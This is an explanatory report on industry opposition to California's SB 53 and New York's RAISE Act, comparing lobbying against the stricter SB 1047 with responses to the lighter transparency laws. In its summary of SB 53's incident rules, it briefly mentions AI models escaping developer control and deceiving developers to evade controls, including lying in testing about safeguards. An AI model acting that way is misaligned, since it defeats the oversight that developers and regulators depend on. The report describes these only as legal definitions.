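# Opposition to Light AI Transparency Laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

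## The test, the opponents and the 2024 bill

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed by their governors in 2025, are state laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In their final form, both are transparency laws that require developers to publish or report what they do about catastrophic risk, but do not set safety standards or forbid any release. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws followed SB 1047, a much stricter California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Technology investors, AI companies and trade associations had campaigned against SB 1047 for months, and many of them then had to decide what they thought of the lighter laws.

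Their decisions are informative because SB 1047 combined safety duties, a ban on some releases, outside audits and large penalties in a single state's law. Investors who feared compliance costs, analysts who thought government should leave software development alone and companies that wanted Congress to act all asked for the same veto. The lighter laws help distinguish these motives because they drop the release ban and most of the penalties but still regulate developers at the state level. An objection that also applies to the lighter laws cannot have rested on the provisions they dropped.

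The test is imperfect because the White House changed hands between the veto and the new laws. An opponent who shifted position may have been responding to that change rather than to the text of a bill.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the opposition is the cost of compliance. If cost drove it, opposition should fall roughly as the duties shrink, and opponents should ask for changes to scope, deadlines and penalties. Those who get these changes should become neutral or at least stop objecting publicly. Cost does not easily explain stubborn opposition from a company that already publishes its safety practices, since it would spend little more to do so under a legal duty. It could explain opposition from an investor in small companies that are currently exempt, who may worry that the threshold will be lowered later.

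Others may have objected on principle, holding that government should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. They should then reject any amended bill that still regulates developers, and object to a federal law with the same content as much as to a state one. This is the easiest of the four explanations to refute, since support for a single federal bill with comparable duties would refute it. But someone who objects only to making developers liable for what other people do with their models can consistently accept a disclosure law, so the exact wording of an objection matters.

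If jurisdiction drove the opposition, opponents should accept the same duties in federal law. But while Congress has no bill to pass, preferring federal law has the same effect as preferring no law. The preference can be tested when Congress has a bill with real duties in it, or when somebody proposes preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) without a federal standard to replace the state laws. An opponent who welcomes preemption without a standard was not asking for a federal rule.

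The last explanation is strategy. A company might fight a mild law because it expects other states to copy it and add to it. Positions might also depend on competitive advantage or an alliance with a political party. One would then expect the reasons to change while the position stays the same, or the position to change while the bill does not. Almost any conduct can look strategic after the fact, however, so strategy should count as the explanation only where the other three fit the evidence poorly.

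Nothing prevents one opponent from having several of these motives at once, or two opponents from signing one letter for different reasons.

### Who the opponents are

Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good in itself or on balance and that government should not slow it. They are chiefly some investors and writers, and not every company that lobbies shares their view. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the investors' case against SB 1047 most clearly in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm credited American success to businesses being free to research and publish largely without regulation until a product reaches the public, and it called 2024 "the worst time" to introduce new burdens. That is close to the accelerationist position, though the firm also allowed that some regulation of AI might be warranted.

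The frontier developers that would have had to carry out the duties disagreed about the bill. Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that a legislative analysis from the summer of 2024 listed Google as opposing the bill unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. "Oppose unless amended" is a formal lobbying position that names the changes that would end the opposition. Anthropic told lawmakers in a letter of 23 July that it could support the bill if they amended it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

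Most of the opponents on the official record were trade associations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 19 registered opponents in June, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Some, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association, have members that are unlikely to train frontier models. No frontier developer appeared on the list under its own name.

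Free-market policy analysts, such as those at the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, don't sell models or pay for compliance departments, so their objections are the most likely to rest on principle. Trump administration officials, the remaining group, were not yet in office in 2024. The closest thing to their position that year was the Republican platform adopted in July. CalMatters noted at the time that the platform pledged to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said stifled innovation.

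### What counts as evidence

A trade association's position does not show where a silent member company stands. Transformer counted Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic as either lobbying against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 or belonging to groups that did, but added that a member does not necessarily share all of a group's positions. Anthropic is on that list, although its own letter offered conditional support. An association has to find a position that many members can tolerate, and it may speak for those who care most. Evidence of a member's position has to come from its own letters, spending or conduct.

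Registered positions are the most convenient evidence, but they are coarse and go out of date. In its analysis of SB 53 the following year, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after late amendments. Requested amendments are better evidence because they show what changes would win an opponent's consent. Spending shows how much an opponent cares, and sometimes what it cares about. The donors behind Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, went beyond writing letters. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Statements after enactment and conduct under the law come last, and they need careful interpretation because a company may comply simply to avoid a fine.

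A company's silence about a provision is also a poor guide to its views. CalMatters found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on them when asked. The companies may have had no objection, or they may have judged that a public attack on whistleblowers would look bad.

### What SB 1047 would have done

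The late-August text, which AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The harms the bill covered included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

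The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to promptly shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol with testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

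From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions.

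The duty of reasonable care distinguishes this bill from a transparency law more than the size of the fines does. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these considerations was conclusive. A developer could therefore have published a protocol, followed it exactly, and still have broken the law because the protocol was not good enough, which cannot happen under a pure disclosure law.

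### The objections on cost

Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly to the bill's cost. It argued that the bill would reach startups, because early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training and the amount of computing used for models was growing about fourfold each year. The firm wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers", whereas a startup would have to pay outside counsel. The point about legal costs is fair, but the claim that the bill would reach startups is weaker. The firm's evidence was that many startups had raised more than $100 million from investors, whereas the bill counted the computing cost of a single model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already addressed such concerns in June, saying that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure and that the required risk assessments broadly matched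 what developers already claimed to do.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) likewise stressed that small teams have little time for compliance, and warned of harsh penalties, including possible imprisonment. In part of its 6 August letter, NVCA criticized wording about "hazardous capabilities" that the Assembly committee had already replaced with "critical harm" in its June amendments. That objection is poor evidence of how NVCA would respond to a better draft.

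The threat of prison became the most heated point of the campaign. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called the claim "categorically false", as quoted in Transformer. The claim grew out of a provision that, as CalMatters explained, made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, which is different from failing to foresee misuse. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that an officer who must swear to the "magnitude" of speculative harms has to make judgement calls under threat of prosecution, and will probably list every risk a lawyer can think of.

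Meta, which lets others download and modify its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing models freely if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. The Chamber of Progress predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies by favoring existing models and the models built on them. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The concern about open models had more substance than the general warnings, because the bill's duty of care extended to foreseeable misuse of copies the developer did not control, even if the shutdown duty covered only copies it did control.

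By late August the legislature had amended the bill to address several of these complaints. It replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a statement signed by a senior officer. It added a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models, after Andreessen Horowitz had complained that there was none. It limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the less vague "reasonable care". It also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, as Anthropic had asked.

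These changes provide a small test, within 2024, of whether cost explains the opposition. Groups that wrote after the changes hardly shifted their positions. But the bill kept its audits, liability and percentage penalties, so someone worried only about cost still had plenty to oppose. Kevin McKinley, who led Meta's policy work in California, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". He could have been objecting to the whole design or taking a bargaining position.

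### The objections of principle

Opponents stated their principle most plainly in a joint letter that NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, sent to Newsom in August with seven other organizations, including the Chamber of Progress, R Street and TechFreedom. The groups acknowledged that SB 1047's supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but said no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that legislators should hold bad actors directly responsible and that the harms the bill aimed to prevent were "entirely theoretical".

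Taken literally, this objection also applies to SB 53, because a disclosure law regulates developers before anyone has misused anything. The signatories made their position somewhat less clear by also complaining about compliance costs and the difficulty of calculating an "average market price" for cloud computing, details that need not matter to someone who rejects the whole law. But lobbyists rarely leave out an argument, so the cost complaints do not show that the objection in principle was insincere.

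Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that building weapons of mass destruction and mounting large cyberattacks are already crimes, so a statute aimed at the technology adds little to laws aimed at the conduct. The obvious reply is that criminal law punishes the culprit after the event, whereas SB 1047 was supposed to prevent a catastrophe by regulating the company best placed to foresee it. Which side is right depends largely on whether the harms are likely and whether punishment would deter the people who might cause them. Neither the firm nor the NetChoice coalition said what evidence of danger would change its mind.

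The California Chamber of Commerce and NVCA made a milder objection, that the bill regulated AI technology as a whole rather than its high-risk applications. Someone who holds this view could still support strict rules on AI in medicine, for example, so the objection does not amount to opposing AI regulation in general.

### The objections on jurisdiction

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August under the heading "OPPOSE" and stressed its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued for federal policies instead of a patchwork of state laws, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California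 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He meant this as a rebuke, but it also makes OpenAI a useful test case, because a company that objects only to which level of government imposes the duties has more or less committed itself to accepting them from Congress.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), accepted that government has an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI, but called the California bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. NVCA identified those efforts as Biden's October 2023 executive order, which made some developers share safety test results with the federal government, and testing guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing. The argument was weak because the federal baseline consisted largely of an executive order that one of the two parties had just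 promised to repeal. Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence in the federal government to act.

Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional argument against SB 1047 based on jurisdiction. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts may strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to Californians "essentially nil". It added that the bill was not limited to developers that do business in California. A similar argument could be made against almost any state law about frontier models, because companies train them in one place and sell them everywhere, but it would be harder to win against a law that imposed a lighter burden.

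Whether states should regulate AI was not a partisan question in 2024. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 on 15 August, according to a later letter published by House Science Committee Democrats. In a passage that the NetChoice coalition quoted, they called it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do with their products. Lofgren had already written to Wiener on 7 August, saying that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to as the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Party affiliation therefore explains little of the opposition to SB 1047.

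Other strategic motives are harder to rule out. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said they were defending small companies against a bill that would protect the market leaders, but Transformer reported that both owned stakes in OpenAI and that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. People were certainly thinking about precedent. Wiener reminded founders that technology companies had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that the law had instead set a standard. An opponent who believed him had a reason to resist the next California law too, even if it was mild.

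### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

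Newsom gave the opponents less than they had asked for. In the longer extract that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He therefore gave almost no support to the objection on jurisdiction, and supported only the milder form of the objection of principle. He also did not hold to his own main complaint about the 2024 bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

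After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so it would be hard to describe the group as a second attempt by the bill's supporters.

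The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It doubted that any single threshold could identify the right models, and wanted the state to be able to change which metrics it used as well as the cutoff values. On transparency, it compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had known more than outsiders about the danger of their product. Developers likewise know the most about their own models, the group reasoned, and outsiders cannot oversee them without that information. It also recommended scrutiny of the models that companies run internally before release, and a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

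Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations, though the legislature adopted only some of them. The report's themes included independent evaluation, and an early version of the bill would have required outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' objections.

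## What trade associations objected to in SB 53

The main trade associations declared their opposition to SB 53 before a committee hearing on 16 July 2025. Their letters addressed the 8 July draft, which contained no audit requirement, revenue threshold or figure for fines. At the hearing, Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement, which legislators had removed by 5 September. Some of the later concessions therefore only reversed changes made at the hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July draft and the amendments that Wiener accepted. The committee analyzed the bill again, in the form that became law, for a hearing on 11 September.

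### What the law requires

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

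Large developers must write and publish a safety framework. It must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and manage the risks of models they use internally. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The state does not judge whether the thresholds are strict enough, but developers must comply with the framework they publish, so a cautious company may promise less in it.

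A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only provide a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card, the document they typically publish with a new model, if it contains this information.

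All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident considerably after July. The theft of a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a system that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards work.

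Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

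The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Such liability was one of the features of SB 1047 that opponents had attacked most often.

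### How the bill changed after July

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote the July letter for a coalition that included technology trade groups. The table compares the coalition's requests with the three versions of the bill.

| Provision | Draft of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Final text | What the coalition wanted in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None | Not yet an issue |
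| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million | No focus on developer size |
| Maximum fine per violation | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, in tiers | $1 million | Enforcement only for material failures |
| Time to correct a violation | None | 30 days for a first minor violation | None | At least 60 days |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Not protected | A separate legal term for them |
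| Internal-use risk assessments | Public | Public | Confidential summaries | Less detail in disclosures generally |
| Who can change the law's scope | Attorney general | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | No unchecked power for the attorney general |
| City and county rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Preempted | Not raised |
| Outright opponents on the register | 2 | – | 5 | – |
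| Opposed unless amended | 4 | – | 4 | – |

No group registered against SB 53 in July had softened its position by September. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, still opposed it unless amended. The Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined the outright opponents.

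The list of opponents grew as the bill got lighter, which seems to count against the cost explanation. But the last amendments had appeared in print only the week before, so the committee's warning about out-of-date positions matters here. The new opponents may have been reacting to the stricter July amendments. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) probably was, since it wrote to Newsom on 12 August, when the audit requirement was presumably still in the bill. It asked him to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form.

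The warning does not apply to CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. In a joint letter that the committee printed in September, they discussed the 5 September text in detail and thanked Wiener for meaningful improvements, but remained opposed.

A comparison with 2024 fits the cost explanation better. SB 1047 had 19 registered opponents in June 2024, whereas SB 53 had nine in September 2025, four of whom named changes that would satisfy them. California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) requested a veto and carried the names of 14 organizations. Only five of them were registered as opponents of SB 53 a year later, and NVCA, the venture capital association, was not one of the five. Some groups may not have bothered to register. Still, CalChamber had called the 2024 bill "broken at its core", and in July 2025 it told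 Wiener that it expected amendments to SB 53 could resolve its concerns.

The best-known concessions mostly did not match what the coalition had requested. The legislature dropped the audits, but the bill had not included them when the coalition first opposed it. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million went against the coalition's main complaint, because it exempted more small developers from the full duties. The coalition did not ask for preemption of local rules in either letter, at least in the extracts that the committee printed. It did object to defining contractors as employees, which it feared would cause confusion about their legal status elsewhere, and suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. The legislature went further than that and left contractors out altogether, so an outside tester or auditor who reports a danger has no protection under SB 53.

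The less visible amendments match the July letter more closely. The coalition wanted developers to be able to rely on their existing model cards instead of writing a separate report, and the final law allows this. It complained that the bill used three overlapping definitions of danger, and legislators merged two of them. The law also excludes harms based on publicly available information and harms to which the model contributed little, as the coalition wanted. The coalition asked for the ban on misleading statements to cover only deliberate ones, but legislators instead exempted statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

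Some changes made the bill stricter. Amendments at the July hearing lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50, and added a requirement to report imminent danger within 24 hours. Both changes stayed in the final law. The coalition still won a large share of its detailed requests, as one would expect if its members cared about the cost and inconvenience of complying.

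### Small developers and the claim to consistency

In their September letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet first objected that SB 53 covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue, although a small company can also build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's working group had used the same example and had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general size.

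The associations overstated how much the revenue threshold exempts smaller companies. A company below $500 million that trains a frontier model still has to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. A developer efficient enough to stay under 10^26 operations would fall outside the law even without the revenue threshold.

The trade associations also described their view as consistent with their position on SB 1047, and they could fairly claim to have said before that size is a poor measure of risk. In its request for a veto of that bill, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a test based on computing power and cost would leave cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. The two positions could seem inconsistent because opponents of SB 1047 had spent months warning that it would crush startups, but the Chamber's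 request had made both arguments, warning that the bill would also hurt startups, small businesses and academics.

The two arguments are also logically compatible. CalChamber's main worry about startups in 2024 was that they would lose access to large models they could build on, and someone can share that worry while thinking that dangerous small models need regulation too. The arguments are harder to reconcile in practice, because a law that covered risky models from developers of every size would put duties directly on some of the small companies CalChamber had claimed to defend. The coalition seems to have recognized this difficulty. In its July 2025 letter, it complained that SB 53 left small developers out, but also warned against stifling innovation among developers with fewer resources.

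This objection is strong evidence that the coalition was not motivated by a principled belief that government should leave AI development alone. In 2024, CalChamber criticized SB 1047 for regulating the technology itself instead of its uses. A year later, it asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", which would regulate development more widely than SB 53 does.

Cost only partly explains the objection. In July the coalition wanted the bill to focus on risk so that it would not cover every large model, which would have spared the coalition's biggest members some work. Competition may also be a motive, because a large company gains when its smaller rivals carry the same duties. The coalition acknowledged in July that the industry disagreed about parts of the bill, and it urged legislators not to give anyone a competitive advantage. But a coalition sincerely concerned about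 dangerous small models would have written much the same letter.

### Modified models, secrets and whistleblowers

The associations wanted the law to make clear that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. This was a much milder form of their 2024 complaint about open models, since SB 53 has no duty of care. Without that clarification, a company might have to report an incident involving someone else's version of its model. In July the coalition called such reporting infeasible. That was an exaggeration, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. But the associations had a point about the wording, which leaves unclear when a modified model stops being the original developer's. One sentence in the statute could settle this, so the objection fits the cost explanation well and doesn't support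 the others.

The associations' more serious objection was that the bill could expose sensitive information. In July the coalition compared the required description of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. The legislature then stopped requiring "specific detail" in the framework and moved the internal-use assessments from public websites to a confidential channel. In September the associations objected to that channel too. They called quarterly reports unnecessary, without mentioning that developers could propose another schedule, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the assessment summaries. The security concern is reasonable, because a state office that collects information on the dangers of unreleased models is an attractive target, but the law directs the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

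The associations went further and asked that developers be allowed to withhold confidential information without justifying the redactions. The law lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Without the duty to explain redactions, an outsider could not tell whether a developer had withheld a legitimate secret or never run a safety test. This change would have damaged SB 53 as a transparency law more than any other the associations wanted. Either the legal costs of writing justifications or a preference for disclosing less could explain the request.

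The trade associations argued that existing law protected whistleblowers well enough and that special rules for one industry would set a poor precedent. California already protects employees who report a violation of law. The working group had found a gap, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly closes this gap even without its special whistleblower rules, because it makes breaking a published framework illegal, so existing law protects an employee who reports it. The associations could have made a good argument from this overlap. The special rules mainly add protection for someone who reports a grave danger that breaks no rule.

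The associations called that part too subjective. Yet a few sentences earlier they had cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as adequate existing protection because, they said, it covers employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". It is inconsistent to rely on that phrase in one law and call nearly the same words unworkable in another. The remark about precedent suggests they also feared that legislators would copy the rules for other industries. It is the letter's clearest hint of a strategic concern, since CalChamber represents businesses far outside AI.

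The trade associations also objected that 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts of an incident. The law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description in that time. The September text also lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, which addresses most of the objection.

In the extracts from the 2025 letters, the coalition asked California for better rules and did not ask it to leave the subject to Congress. In 2024, by contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce had described the dangers covered by SB 1047 as global issues that called for federal solutions. SB 53 partly accommodates businesses that prefer federal rules by letting the emergency office designate federal laws or guidance as equivalent if they are at least as strict.

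### The fines

The associations called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million regardless of training cost, while SB 1047's would have risen with it. For a model with $100 million in training compute, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

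A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with $10 billion, it is 0.01%. But a developer that missed four quarterly summaries would owe $4 million if a court imposed the maximum for each, or at most 0.8% of its revenue.

SB 1047 reserved its percentage fines for violations that caused or imminently threatened harm, while SB 53 allows fines even when nobody has been harmed, for instance when a company fails to publish a report. This partly supports the complaint about paperwork, although the fines are modest.

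This objection had more force after the September amendments than it would have had in July. Under the 16 July amendments, the maximum fine was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, and a developer had 30 days to correct a first one without a fine. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody or an unknowing one that created a danger. Only a knowing violation that created a serious danger could bring a fine of $1 million, or $10 million if repeated. The September amendments replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million. The committee described the change as a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is true of the worst violations. For a late report, the maximum rose a hundredfold and the chance to correct it without a fine disappeared. A court would still have to consider how minor the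 violation was.

The associations' request was therefore reasonable, and the legislature had partly granted it before reversing itself. Of their objections, this one also best fits the cost explanation, provided that costs include more than fines. A company with $500 million in revenue would not fight a law to avoid a rare $1 million fine. The larger burdens are probably lawyers' time and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit. Unlike a lower maximum fine, a period for correction would reduce both.

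### The outright opponents

It is harder to tell why some groups rejected the bill completely. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group registered its opposition, but the committee printed no letter from it in either analysis, so its motive is unclear. The Chamber of Progress explained its opposition in a July letter, but parts of the letter did not match the bill. The group criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the 8 July draft of SB 53, so it may have been working from an old text. It also warned that startups would carry a heavy administrative burden, although the draft covered only developers that had used more than 10^26 operations.

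The group also complained about the time that detailed safety plans would take and about the exposure of business secrets. It said that developers should not have to spend resources on "hypothetical risks" when they could address harms that had occurred. Amending the deadlines or fines would not answer this objection to spending on hypothetical risks. The group did suggest a threshold based on a model's capabilities and uses, so it may not have rejected every law on the subject.

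Both groups had signed NetChoice's August 2024 letter against SB 1047, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The other six signatories do not appear on SB 53's register, although their objection to regulating development should have led them to oppose it. Policy institutes often make their case in articles instead of registering a position, so their absence does not show that they changed their minds.

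Among SB 53's opponents, the Consumer Technology Association has the earlier record that most clearly suggests an objection to state rather than federal regulation. In *CTA Statement on Governor Newsom Veto of AI Bill SB 1047* (2024), its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, called for a national framework to avoid a confusing patchwork of rules. In an August 2025 letter opposing SB 53 and four other bills, however, the group emphasized their broad scope and "heavy-handed nature." It criticized the bills together, so its specific objections to SB 53 are largely unclear.

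### After the legislature's vote

The Senate, which had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0, approved the final text by 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill then went to Newsom for his decision. At the same stage in 2024, his office had received public veto requests from both large industry coalitions. No trade association appears to have published a similar request against the final text of SB 53, though some may have lobbied him privately.

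On 19 September, CCIA led a group of organizations in asking Newsom to veto a bill on children and AI. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) thanked legislators for their amendments but still asked for a veto. The friendly remarks in the September letter on SB 53 are thus poor evidence that CCIA had accepted that bill. Better evidence is that CCIA had the time and allies to campaign against SB 53 but seems to have used them against AB 1064 instead.

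On 29 September, NetChoice requested vetoes of five bills in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025). SB 53 was not among them, but this is limited evidence of NetChoice's position on the bill because Newsom signed it that same day.

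## How AI companies and investors responded to SB 53

The companies that SB 53 regulates left most of the public argument to their trade associations. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, no frontier developer registered against SB 53, and Anthropic registered in support. This time Wiener had asked the industry for suggestions, writing to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July 2025. Most companies then stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025).

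The companies were less neutral in private. Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, reported in early September that tech companies were still pushing back, mostly in Wiener's office. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but Transformer did not say which companies made which complaints. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team on whistleblowers because they feared bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information. When the newspaper asked who had requested the September amendments, Wiener's office said it could not answer, and the Senate Rules Committee released no direct communications with the senator or his staff. The public record therefore probably understates how much the companies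 resisted, though people outside the negotiations can't tell by how much.

### Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments appeared. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic (2025) said that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier AI, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Many opponents also preferred federal regulation, but gave that preference as their reason for resisting state laws.

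Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 concerned competition between developers. It already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, and it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. As long as these practices are voluntary, a company can move faster than its rivals by testing or disclosing less, which gives the rivals a reason to do the same. A legal duty reduces that incentive for every company it covers, though a developer under pressure may still weaken the framework it has written for itself.

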